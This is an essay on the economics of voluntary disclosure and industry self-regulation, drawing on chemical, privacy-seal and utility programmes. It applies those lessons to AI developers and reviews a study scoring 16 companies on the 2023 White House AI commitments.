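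If the seller says that a box contains at least six apples, buyers conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a seller who says nothing must have an empty box. The seller's best policy is therefore to state the true number, even when it is low.

Economists call this unravelling. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes how it starts with the firm that has the best news. Once that firm discloses its news, the audience knows that no silent firm has the best news, so the firm with the second-best news has a reason to disclose too, and so on. If AI developers behaved like this, a government would hardly need to press them to publish test results, because everyone would assume the worst about any developer that stayed silent.

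Milgrom reached the same conclusion with a "persuasion game", in which an interested party, such as a regulated firm, chooses what to tell a decision-maker, such as a regulator. The regulator responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that any information the firm withholds is very unfavourable, so the firm's best response is to disclose everything.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst fact reported. On this theory, an AI developer that ran 40 safety tests and expected the public to read about five would publicise its best five. Readers could correct for that if they knew about the other 35, but they usually can't find out how many tests a developer ran.

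### What disclosure costs change

Grossman warned that the result fails when disclosure is costly. To calculate by how much, suppose each developer's quality is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If a developer publishes its results, the public values it at its true quality, but publishing costs it c. If it stays silent, the public values it at the average quality of all silent developers.

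Suppose that developers above some threshold t publish and the others do not. The silent ones then have qualities between 0 and t, with an average of t/2. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so

t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

Developers disclose if their safety is above 2c, where c is the cost of publishing. If publishing is free, the threshold is zero and unravelling is complete, so silence implies the lowest level of safety. At a cost of 0.1 the bottom fifth stay silent, at 0.3 the bottom 60% do, and at 0.5 or more practically nobody publishes. Silence is still a bad sign at a cost of 0.3, but a much weaker one than when publishing is free, because some of the silent developers are safer than average.

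If staying silent carries a penalty p, the developer at the threshold compares t − c with t/2 − p, and the threshold falls to 2(c − p). With c = 0.3 and p = 0.2, only the bottom 20% stay silent, instead of the bottom 60% without the penalty. In this model more pressure always gives the public more information, whereas in the example with 200 developers it gave them less. The difference arises because a published result that outsiders can check is informative even if the developer was pressed to publish it, but people learn something from a signature only if some developers would have withheld theirs. The public will therefore learn more if a government that intends to press developers anyway presses them to publish results rather than to sign.

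### Where the assumptions fail for AI

Publishing test results usually has drawbacks for an AI developer. It can delay a launch or show competitors how a model works, and a detailed account of a model's dangerous abilities could help the people most likely to misuse them. Developers therefore sometimes have legitimate reasons to withhold results, and a responsible developer may have better reasons than a careless one.

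Safety is also harder to verify than the number of apples in a box. Dye (1986) noted in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* that most theories predict full disclosure only when firms can make credible announcements. A developer can credibly report its score on a public test that others can repeat. A claim that months of internal testing found nothing alarming is much harder to check, and a developer with something to hide could make the same claim.

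The theory also assumes that everyone knows the seller has counted the apples. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied why managers are reluctant to release information even when releasing it would not hurt their firms' earnings. In his model a manager may have nothing to disclose, and investors cannot tell an uninformed manager from one who is hiding bad news.

Suppose there are again 100 developers whose quality varies evenly between 0 and 1, and publishing is free. 75 of them have tested their models for some danger and 25 have not, but outsiders cannot tell which are which. The 25 tested developers with results below one third stay silent. They average one sixth and the 25 untested developers average one half, so the silent group averages one third. A developer with a result just under one third does better by staying silent, and one with a result just over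 it does better by publishing. Unravelling therefore stops at one third, even though publishing is free.

Grubb (2011), in *Developing a Reputation for Reticence*, points out that a sender can hide bad news by staying silent only to the extent that the audience believes it may have no news. It is easy to believe that a small start-up never tested whether its model could help someone make a weapon, but much harder to believe it of a large frontier developer with its own safety team. A developer that expects a bad result and fears having to disclose it can also choose not to run the test. Government testing removes that option, because somebody other than the developer decides what to look for. Even a public record of which tests a developer ran, without the results, would make silence more suspicious.

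Developers may not know how their audience will react, either. CLS Blue Sky Blog gives this uncertainty as a reason for firms to stay silent. Evidence that a model is very good at finding software flaws might alarm a regulator and please a defence ministry. The audience may also not know what to ask. Grossman thought laws requiring disclosure were most useful in this situation, and gave the example of a house with so many possible defects that a buyer could not list them. A new AI model is at least as hard to ask about as a house. But Grossman warned that sellers who fear lawsuits may disclose so much that buyers cannot find the facts that matter, and a safety report of several hundred pages could have the same effect.

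### Deals made under the threat of a law

In the model so far, the government fixes the terms and each developer accepts or refuses them. In practice, companies often bargain over the terms while a law is in prospect. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator and a polluting firm that negotiate a voluntary agreement, knowing that the legislature may act if they fail. They followed it with a journal article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). They found that with a single firm, there is always some deal that leaves both sides better off. The firm generally accepts a larger cut in pollution when a law is more likely. If a law is likely enough, the firm may, but will not necessarily, agree to the cut that is best for society.

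SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of teaching slides based on Charles Kolstad's environmental economics textbook, gives a numerical example of a similar bargain. The slides' printed answers contain mistakes, so the figures here come from their equations. If talks with a cement firm fail, there is a 50% chance of a law that would make the firm cut pollution by 80 units at a cost of 20 per unit. The law would cost the firm 1,600, so refusing a deal has an expected cost of 800. Voluntary cuts cost only 10 per unit because the firm can choose its own methods, so it will accept a deal of up to 80 units. The regulator would accept as little as 20 units, since that does the public as much good as a 50% chance of the law.

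At a 25% chance of a law, the same firm would accept at most 40 units. Above about 56%, it would accept 90, the best level for society when cuts cost 10 each. The firm is equally public-spirited in every case. How strict the terms of a voluntary AI agreement are may likewise show how likely the companies thought a law was.

A firm may also sign without intending to comply. Segerson and Miceli took the chance of a law as fixed, but *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) models a legislature that the polluter can lobby. The agreement in this model is not legally binding, so the regulator can punish a broken promise only by asking for the law later. Suppose keeping the promise would cost a firm 6 now and the law, including lobbying against it, would cost 10 later. If the firm gives later costs half the weight of present ones, it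 counts the law as 5, so it signs, breaks its promise and gains time. An AI developer in close competition might value a year without regulation very highly.

When the threat is to a whole industry, even the list of who joined can mislead. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, gave an example with two identical firms, each of which emits 10 units of pollution and earns $100. The regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 units to 16 and will tax both firms if they miss the target, leaving each with $64. If both firms join and share the cut, each earns $96. But if only one joins, it makes the whole cut and earns $84, while the other does nothing and keeps its $100. The joiner still prefers $84 to $64, so in equilibrium exactly one firm joins.

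The two firms are identical, so an observer would be wrong to conclude that the one that joined cared more about the environment. The same could be true of AI developers if a few signatures were enough to prevent a law. A company has much less opportunity to free-ride in this way when the threat is aimed at it alone, such as the loss of its own contract, because no other company can remove that threat by joining.

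Companies that negotiate as a group reveal even less about themselves individually. In *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Manzini (2000) found that the firm with "the most aggressive attitude towards environmental control" essentially determines the outcome. If that holds for AI, the wording of a joint pledge mostly reflects what the toughest negotiator would accept, and the other signatories might have agreed to more.

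Some voluntary programmes have no threat behind them. Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, found no serious threat behind the American climate programmes of the 1990s. The officials they interviewed at the Environmental Protection Agency did not mention threats, and the government had turned to voluntary schemes partly because its proposed energy tax had failed in Congress. Johnson & Johnson joined several of the programmes for modest benefits such as free software, technical advice and a telephone hotline.

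When firms face no consequences for refusing, those that join tend to be the ones that already perform well, since they have the least to change. The SRCC slides treat this as a drawback because the worst polluters stay out, but it helps anyone trying to tell good firms from bad ones. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, cites several scholars who think voluntary schemes work best when backed by a strong threat. They may be right about pollution, but if the threat makes every firm join, joining reveals little about any one of them.

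### What makes joining informative

Joining is good evidence of safety only if the terms burden an unsafe developer more than a safe one. A large burden is not enough by itself. A $5 million fee, for example, would mostly keep out small companies, whatever their safety record. Testing by people with enough time and access to find serious flaws is much better, especially if the developer must postpone its launch until it has fixed what they find. The burden of joining then depends directly on how many flaws the model has.

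A warranty also costs the seller more when the product is worse. Grossman pointed out that a lawyer who cannot prove his skill can offer to charge far less if he loses the case. In his model every seller ends up offering a full warranty, so buyers cannot tell from the warranty which products are good, but they are covered either way. An AI developer could similarly promise to pay for the harm its models cause. That would work for ordinary losses, but less well for a disaster that cost more than the company was worth.

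Publishing the results lets the public learn from a programme even when everyone has joined it. The published results need to show which tests the testers ran and which they could not finish, since otherwise readers cannot tell whether the testers found no problem or did not complete the test. Where details would help attackers, the testers could publish a judgement on each danger without explaining how they reached it. Readers would then have to trust the testers, so it would matter a good deal whether they could publish an unwelcome judgement without a minister's approval.

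Finally, developers need a real option to refuse, which in the model means that the penalty for refusing is small enough that an unsafe developer would prefer to stay out. Officials' assurances that a programme is voluntary are poor evidence, because officials would say the same if they were putting heavy pressure on developers to join. Better evidence is a developer that refused and still kept its contracts and received its permits on the usual schedule.

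## Voluntary programmes in other industries: who joined and what changed

Researchers have tested voluntary programmes most thoroughly in industries older than AI, where hundreds of companies chose whether to join. In the best cases, every company had to report its pollution to the government, member or not, so researchers can try to separate selection effects (how companies that joined already differed from those that didn't) from treatment effects (what joining changed).

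### Who joined

During the 1980s Americans lost confidence in the chemical industry, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Industry polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for the mistakes of careless ones. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade association, adopted Responsible Care and required every member to follow it. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Members assessed themselves every year, and the programme did not require outsiders to check the results. In the Canadian version, a visiting team checked them.

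*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) covers about 1,500 American chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The pollution data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which all but the smallest plants must report their emissions. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were and compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business.

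Firms were more likely to be members of Responsible Care if they polluted more than their peers, were large, worked in dirtier parts of the industry, or had names or brands that a sample of business students recognised. King and Lenox suggest that poor performers had the most to gain, because membership gave them some protection against critics and lawsuits. Membership may be weak evidence of a firm's opinion of the programme itself, since the programme came with belonging to the association, and dirty firms did not rush to join after 1990. King and Lenox also concede that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

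Online privacy seals attracted poor performers too. For up to $7,999 a year, a website could display a seal from TRUSTe, a certification body whose founding companies preferred private certification to the regulation the Federal Trade Commission was threatening. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined about half a million of the most visited websites, using data from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed, and it installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Among the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4% proved untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one. The gap remained when Edelman allowed for the sites' popularity, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

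TRUSTe's seal was easy to get, and TRUSTe had revoked only two certifications in ten years. It had also concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of these findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because a programme can attract bad sites and still make each of them a little better. Edelman compared sites at one point in time, so he could not measure whether certification had improved them. But his comparison is the one that matters to a shopper deciding whether to trust a site with a seal. Its two weaknesses are that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and that SiteAdvisor looked for spam and spyware, while TRUSTe's rules were mainly about privacy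 policies.

A stricter competitor, BBBOnLine, did better, with 3 untrustworthy sites out of 287. Edelman credits its detailed checks on applicants and concludes that its seal had some value. Three sites are too few to be sure, and among sites with forms or downloads, he estimated that those with the seal were less trustworthy, though the difference was not statistically significant. BBBOnLine's checks were also slow. It had issued only 631 privacy certificates, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

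### What changed after joining

The American chemical industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50% over the ten years that King and Lenox studied. Someone who saw only the members' reports might well have credited Responsible Care for the reduction.

King and Lenox could check this against firms outside the programme. After 1990 the annual rate at which non-members reduced their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by about 2. Economists call this kind of comparison, also used in the driving course example, "difference in differences". It is misleading if the two groups' rates would have changed by different amounts without the programme. Members that had already made the cheapest cuts, for example, would have slowed down even if the programme was working.

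A different method, fixed effects, compares each firm with itself before and after it joined. When King and Lenox used it, the members' slower progress relative to their peers was no longer statistically significant. The method uses only firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. King and Lenox therefore do not claim that Responsible Care made its members worse. They are more confident that it did not make them improve faster, which seems right for toxic emissions. Their data could not show whether members had fewer accidents.

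Non-members are also not always a reliable comparison group. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention to the firms outside it, which then improved. Similarly, if a threat of regulation is aimed at every firm, those that refuse to sign may also clean up, closing the gap between the two groups even though the threat worked. Comparing joiners with refusers can therefore miss most of what the pressure achieved, because it measures only what signing added.

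The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set clearer goals for its 33/50 programme, launched in 1991. Companies promised to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. The EPA measured the cuts from 1988 levels, so reductions made before the programme began also counted. Some of the companies had been under pressure from bad publicity. According to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, firms featured prominently in an advertisement about big polluters immediately went to the EPA and pledged to do better.

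Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that chemical firms that joined the programme cut their toxic releases by more than those that did not. Firms joined partly for public recognition and partly to avoid the costs of liability and mandatory rules. Such firms might have cut their pollution anyway, so Khanna and Damon corrected for selection. The usual correction estimates how likely each firm was to join, given its size, products and history, and allows for that likelihood when comparing emissions. It works best when some factor led firms to join but did not otherwise affect their pollution. Such factors are hard to find, because most things that make a company want to join a pollution programme also make it want to pollute less.

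Later studies of 33/50 reached different conclusions. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) lists a 2007 re-analysis by Vidovic and Khanna among studies finding little measurable improvement from self-regulation. *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) again found that participants cut releases significantly faster, but the effect was weaker when participation was recorded by firm rather than by plant. One likely reason is that a company could join without involving all its plants, so counting every plant as a participant would dilute any effect. The programme probably reduced releases at the plants that took part, but the estimates vary too much with the data and method to say by how much.

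All these studies relied on legally required pollution reports. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) chose such reports for their plant-level study because companies' voluntary accounts of their progress are unreliable. They cite work by Kim and Lyon showing that companies which voluntarily reported greenhouse gas cuts to the US government did so selectively, and that the cuts may have been no more than "greenwash".

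### Companies that report their own violations

The EPA's Audit Policy can reduce penalties for a company that looks for its own violations, reports them and promises to keep monitoring itself. A company has more to lose by admitting a violation than by signing a code, so in theory an admission should be a better signal of its intentions. Toffel and Short tested this on plants subject to the Clean Air Act. On average, plants that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. The improvement was clear among plants with clean records, but Toffel and Short found no evidence of it among plants with a history of violations.

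The EPA's inspectors gave what Toffel and Short call an "inspection holiday" to self-reporting plants with good records, but did not significantly relax their scrutiny of the others. In the 2011 version of the study, Toffel and Short concluded that the plants' later behaviour justified the lighter enforcement.

This is more encouraging than the research on Responsible Care, but selection is still a concern. A plant may report a violation because a new manager has arrived and is determined to clean it up. Emissions would then fall even without the Audit Policy, and the plant's past record would give no sign of the manager's plans. Splitting the plants by past record also shows that a single average can hide two different groups. A regulator who relied on the average would trust the plants with bad records too much.

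The lighter inspections are also relevant to how voluntary such programmes are. The EPA had said that participation in 33/50 was "enforcement neutral", meaning that companies would receive no extra scrutiny for refusing and no relief for joining (Innes and Sam, 2008). Under the Audit Policy, inspectors did go easier on companies that came forward. This was broadly in keeping with what the policy openly offered, though the details were not spelled out, but companies considering any EPA programme could reasonably have expected some goodwill for joining.

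### Watching and warning

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined when a commitment to self-policing led to better compliance at hundreds of plants covered by the Clean Air Act. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor records were less likely to follow through. In *Virtue or Else*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review, Short concludes that monitoring companies works better than threatening them.

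The finding about threats needs some care because regulators threaten plants they already suspect, and those plants might have broken their promises anyway. Controlling for past violations removes part of this problem, but inspectors often know things about a plant that no database contains. The finding about inspections is easier to believe, since inspectors presumably also spend more time on troublesome plants, which would make heavy inspection look worse than it is.

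If the result holds, officials who want companies to keep voluntary promises should spend less effort on getting the promises and more on checking them afterwards. Responsible Care had neither threats nor much checking in its early years. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time King and Lenox wrote.

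By 2002 the association had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cited a federal government report as saying that his research with Lenox had a direct role in improving the programme. By then King thought that effective schemes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and usually on outsiders who check compliance. That fits with Short and Toffel's work if the threat stays in the background for companies that break their promises, and isn't used to penalise companies that refuse to make one.

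### Early and late joiners

Companies that join a voluntary programme early may differ from those that join later. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied Climate Challenge, a programme of the late 1990s in which American electric utilities promised the Department of Energy they would limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Participants as a whole did not cut emissions significantly more than non-participants, but early joiners did more than late joiners, whose participation was largely symbolic.

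The early joiners faced more political pressure in their home states, so they were not simply more public-spirited. This was true even though Lyon and Maxwell found that no serious federal threat stood behind the climate programmes of that decade. Once the early joiners had given Climate Challenge a good reputation, other utilities could benefit from it with little effort. Utilities chose when to join, so this comparison cannot prove that joining early made them try harder. It does show that an overall average can hide a programme's success with some of its members.

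Edelman used old lists of certified sites to trace a similar change in TRUSTe's membership. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. He had to judge the old members by their later behaviour, so a site that was honest in 1998 but went bad afterwards would count as untrustworthy in the early figures. The trend still fits his explanation that users form a good opinion of a seal from its first members and are slow to revise it, which gives worse sites time to profit.

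Responsible Care shows no such decline. Firms that joined after 1990 looked much like existing members, probably because the association had included dirty firms from the beginning. A programme's first members are therefore not always its best, and anyone judging an AI pledge by its first signatories would need to know what those signatories stood to gain.

### What carries over to AI

The biggest difference between AI and these industries is that AI has far fewer companies. Suppose there are ten frontier developers and six join a testing programme. Over the next year, four of the six joiners (67%) become measurably safer, as does one of the four that stayed out (25%). If five of the ten were going to improve anyway and joining made no difference, a gap at least this large in the joiners' favour would still arise by chance about 26% of the time. With the same percentages among King and Lenox's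 1,500 firms, the gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance. If all ten developers join, there are no non-participants to compare them with. Wang et al.'s study of the 2023 White House commitments has this problem, because all 16 companies it scores had signed.

Comparing each developer with its own past avoids the need for outsiders, but the developer's products change too. A chemical plant often made much the same product in 1996 as in 1990, while an AI developer may replace its best model several times in six years, and the new model can do things the old one could not. If the newer model fails more safety tests, the developer may have become careless, or it may have been just as careful with a more dangerous product. A better test would compare models of similar ability from developers inside and outside the programme, but there may be only two or three such models at a time.

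There is also no agreed measure of harm from AI models. King and Lenox could combine arsenic and chlorine emissions into one total because the EPA had already set a danger threshold for each chemical, and an alternative scale gave the same findings. There is no accepted way to combine the harm from a model that helps with a cyberattack with the harm from one that deceives its users. Developers choose many of their own tests, and their published scores resemble the voluntary greenhouse gas reports more than the Toxics Release Inventory. The worst accidents are also too rare to use as a measure. King and Lenox left out chemical accidents for that reason and measured routine emissions, which people living near a plant cared about anyway. An AI model's routine failures may be a much poorer guide to its chance of causing a disaster.

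These problems limit what anyone can prove about AI programmes, but the reasons companies had for joining earlier programmes apply fairly well to AI developers. They share a reputation, as chemical companies did, and a serious accident at one could bring regulation on all of them. Counting participants also raises a problem much like that of counting plants in 33/50, because a developer may sign an agreement and then submit only some of its models. A researcher should therefore record which models the testers saw as well as which companies signed.

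TRUSTe's customers paid for their own certification, and AI developers that hire their own auditors will also be paying for theirs. Close examination by an outside body might be a more workable remedy for AI than it was for websites, because the body could examine ten developers closely, whereas BBBOnLine had thousands of applicants and could not.

American nuclear power may be a better precedent for AI than chemicals, because the AI industry has so few companies. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the political scientist Joseph Rees credits with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave its own assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Cooperation was also easier for nuclear operators because regulation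 limited the competition between them. AI developers compete hard to release the next model, and the American and British testing bodies have no comparable power to order a shutdown.

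## The 2023 White House commitments and how far companies kept them

On 21 July 2023, President Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on AI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed on 12 September, and Apple in July 2024. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani later scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the first comprehensive study of how well AI companies kept a promise to a government.

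### The eight commitments

In the official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to:

1. have their own staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangers ("red-teaming"), including help with weapons or hacking;
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model;
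4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, their limits and their proper uses;
7. give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The July text applied its promises about particular models only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", and listed GPT-4 among the models at that frontier. Read literally, those promises did not yet apply to a company whose best model was weaker than GPT-4. For the companies that signed in September, the White House set the threshold at each company's own best model instead.

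Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not said how test results would affect decisions to release a model. A company could find a serious danger and release the model anyway without clearly breaking any of the eight commitments. The companies also did not say when they would publish a model's weights for anyone to download, as Meta had done with some of its most advanced models.

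The companies knew that binding rules might follow. In May 2023 Biden and Vice President Harris had called in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI "to underscore their responsibility". The White House's July fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), announced that the administration was drafting an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. In September, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the promises as a "bridge to government action". Biden signed the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October, but Congress passed no equivalent law.

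None of these documents mentions a penalty for refusing. The administration was going to write its order whether or not any one company signed, so a company that refused probably risked mainly its reputation and some influence over the order. This was milder pressure, at least in public, than the FCC put on the television networks in 1974.

The White House did not publish a list of the companies it asked, so it is hard to say which ones refused. Seamans, in *Making Sense of Tech Companies’ AI Commitments to the White House*, called Apple and Elon Musk's xAI notably absent from the July group. Apple signed a year later, but xAI never publicly did. FedScoop, in *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, could not establish whether anyone had invited xAI.

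### What the companies were already doing

Early on, *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* noted that the companies might already be following most of the promises. Prem Trivedi of New America, a think tank, told FedScoop that they were broad and not "game-changing commitments".

The evidence behind the companies' scores partly supports this. Meta earned points for a climate research partnership and an education programme it had described in 2022, and Salesforce earned one for its part in a child-protection task force announced in 2019. In April 2023, three months before it signed, OpenAI had launched its "bug bounty", which pays outsiders for finding flaws.

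Other practices began after the companies signed. Google extended its bug bounty to generative AI, and in 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to new models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices, five days after the July announcement. Companies rarely set up an industry body that quickly, so they had probably planned it while negotiating the commitments. They may have created the forum to satisfy the second promise, or agreed to that promise because they were already planning the forum.

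### How the researchers scored 16 companies

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the official wording. They searched the companies' own public documents up to 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks and journalism. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of them, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The paper calls this substantial agreement, but two people who each awarded half the points at random would agree about 50% of the time. The researchers blame many of the disputes on vague wording. For instance, it is hard to say what a company must do to keep a promise of "protecting children".

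The average score was 52% in the published abstract, though figures across the paper's versions go as high as 54%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple lowest, with 13% (four points). Every company described what its model could do, which also helps to market it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a standing arrangement to give the government non-public information about risks, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

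Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. They scored highest on marking AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92%, but half of them passed automatically because their flagship models produced neither. The automatic pass was worth four points, the same as Apple's total score across all the commitments. Apple's models produced images, and it earned no points for marking them.

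### Model weights, point by point

Three indicators measured the commitment on model weights. A company earned one point for describing security controls specifically for its weights, one for having a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and one for restricting the weights to people who needed access. General statements about cybersecurity did not count.

Anthropic scored two out of three points, or 67%. It earned the first point for measures such as requiring two people to approve access, and the second because its safety policy mentioned an insider risk programme. It missed the third because it described tools for managing access without saying that they restricted access to the weights. OpenAI and Microsoft also scored 67%, earning the first and third points. Amazon and Google each earned one point.

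Three companies scored 67%, two scored 33% and 11 scored zero, for an average of 17%. The published paper also gives the average as 23% in one place. That figure appears to come from giving Palantir all three points because it builds no frontier models and so has no frontier model weights to protect. The choice between the two averages depends on whether a promise that does not apply to a company counts as kept or broken. It would be better to leave Palantir out of the average.

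Several companies that scored zero came close to earning credit. Cohere said it limited access to its cloud systems, and Inflection said it restricted access to data and code, but neither mentioned model weights. Meta stated its intentions but did not show that it had carried them out.

### Why early signatories scored higher

The companies that signed first did much better.

| Signed | Months before scoring | Scores | Average |
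|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 17 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | 15 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Adobe 37%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 43% |
| July 2024 | 5 | Apple 13% | 13% |

Wang and colleagues report an average of 44.6% for the September group, slightly higher than the average calculated from their printed company scores, but the gap is about 25 points with either figure.

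Companies that signed later had less time before the scoring to change their practices and write about them. This may well have lowered Apple's score, since it had only five months. But it can hardly explain the difference between the first two groups, which signed less than eight weeks apart and both had more than 15 months.

Company size alone does not explain the scores. Apple, IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce and Adobe are all very large, but each scored far below Anthropic, which was much smaller at the time. Size could still matter, because a large company can afford staff to write model reports and answer researchers' questions. That would fit the low scores of Inflection and Stability AI, both start-ups.

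The type of business explains more about the scores. Six of the seven July signatories were building frontier models, and the promises were written with such companies in mind. Palantir mainly sells data software, Adobe sells design tools, and Scale AI sells data services. Some of the promises made little sense for these three companies, so they could score badly without being careless.

The scoring also favours frontier developers more directly, because belonging to the Frontier Model Forum was enough to earn two of the 30 points, or almost 7%. Those six companies were all members. They would still be well ahead without those points, averaging about 68%. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the forum, scored the same as four of the September group.

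The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, most of the gap is a selection effect, as the gap between early and late joiners of the utilities' Climate Challenge may have been. The White House did some of the selecting, since it approached the leading developers first.

### Silence and failure

A company scored zero on an indicator if the researchers found no public evidence, whether it had broken the promise or had kept it and said nothing. Only the sixth commitment, on public reports, required companies to publish what they were doing. The score for any other promise is therefore roughly

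share of companies with the practice × share of those that disclose it.

A score of 17% for securing weights could mean that 17% of companies did it and all of them said so, or that 85% did it and only one in five said so. Readers can't tell which from the score alone. Companies have the best reasons to keep quiet about security, because a detailed description of their defences would help a thief. OpenAI, for example, earned no point for detecting insider threats, although a 2024 news story had reported that it was hiring someone to investigate its own employees.

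Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that it is fair to judge the companies on what they publish, because the companies made these promises in public and have said that they support transparency. They add that using only the companies' own statements lets each company control its score. And since at least one company met every indicator on weight security, the others could probably reveal more without making their weights easier to steal.

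The last argument is the strongest, because a company can state that it has an insider threat programme without explaining how the programme works. But this shows only that silent companies could have said more, not whether they had broken their promises. Although the score is a good measure of how much an outsider could verify at the end of 2024, it is a poor guide to how secure the weights were. When the first companies signed, Tim Fist, a researcher at the think tank CNAS (2023), wanted them to be able to prove that they had met a commitment, because doing something on paper can be very different from doing it well enough.

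The sixth commitment, on public reporting, gives a fairer test because a company that stays silent has failed to keep it. The average score on it was 64%. The July group averaged about 75% and the September group about 61%, a gap of roughly 15 points compared with 25 overall. Part of the overall gap may therefore reflect how much the companies chose to say about their other practices. Apple earned one of the seven points for public reporting, so secrecy about security does not excuse most of its low score.

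Scoring disclosure can also be too generous. In Transformer's 2024 article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues, however, gave OpenAI full marks for rewarding outside reports. OpenAI may have changed the programme between the two assessments, or Stein-Perlman and Wang's team may have read its terms differently. Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly.

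The same article cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week. The rubric records whether a company tests for the dangers on the White House's list, but not how long the testers had. The researchers also awarded points even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta's work with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

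### Why the scores cannot show what signing caused

OpenAI could have scored 83% whether or not signing changed its behavior. The researchers had no non-signatories to compare with, and they scored each company only once, about a year and a half after the first signatures, so they had no earlier scores either.

A better study would apply the same 30 indicators to documents from before July 2023 and to developers that never signed, such as xAI. The comparison would still be weak, because there were few non-signatories at the frontier and the October 2023 executive order put pressure on signatories and non-signatories alike. Wang and colleagues do not claim that signing caused the practices they found. They recommend that, within six months of signing, companies report what they did for each commitment, partly to show which actions they would not have taken otherwise.

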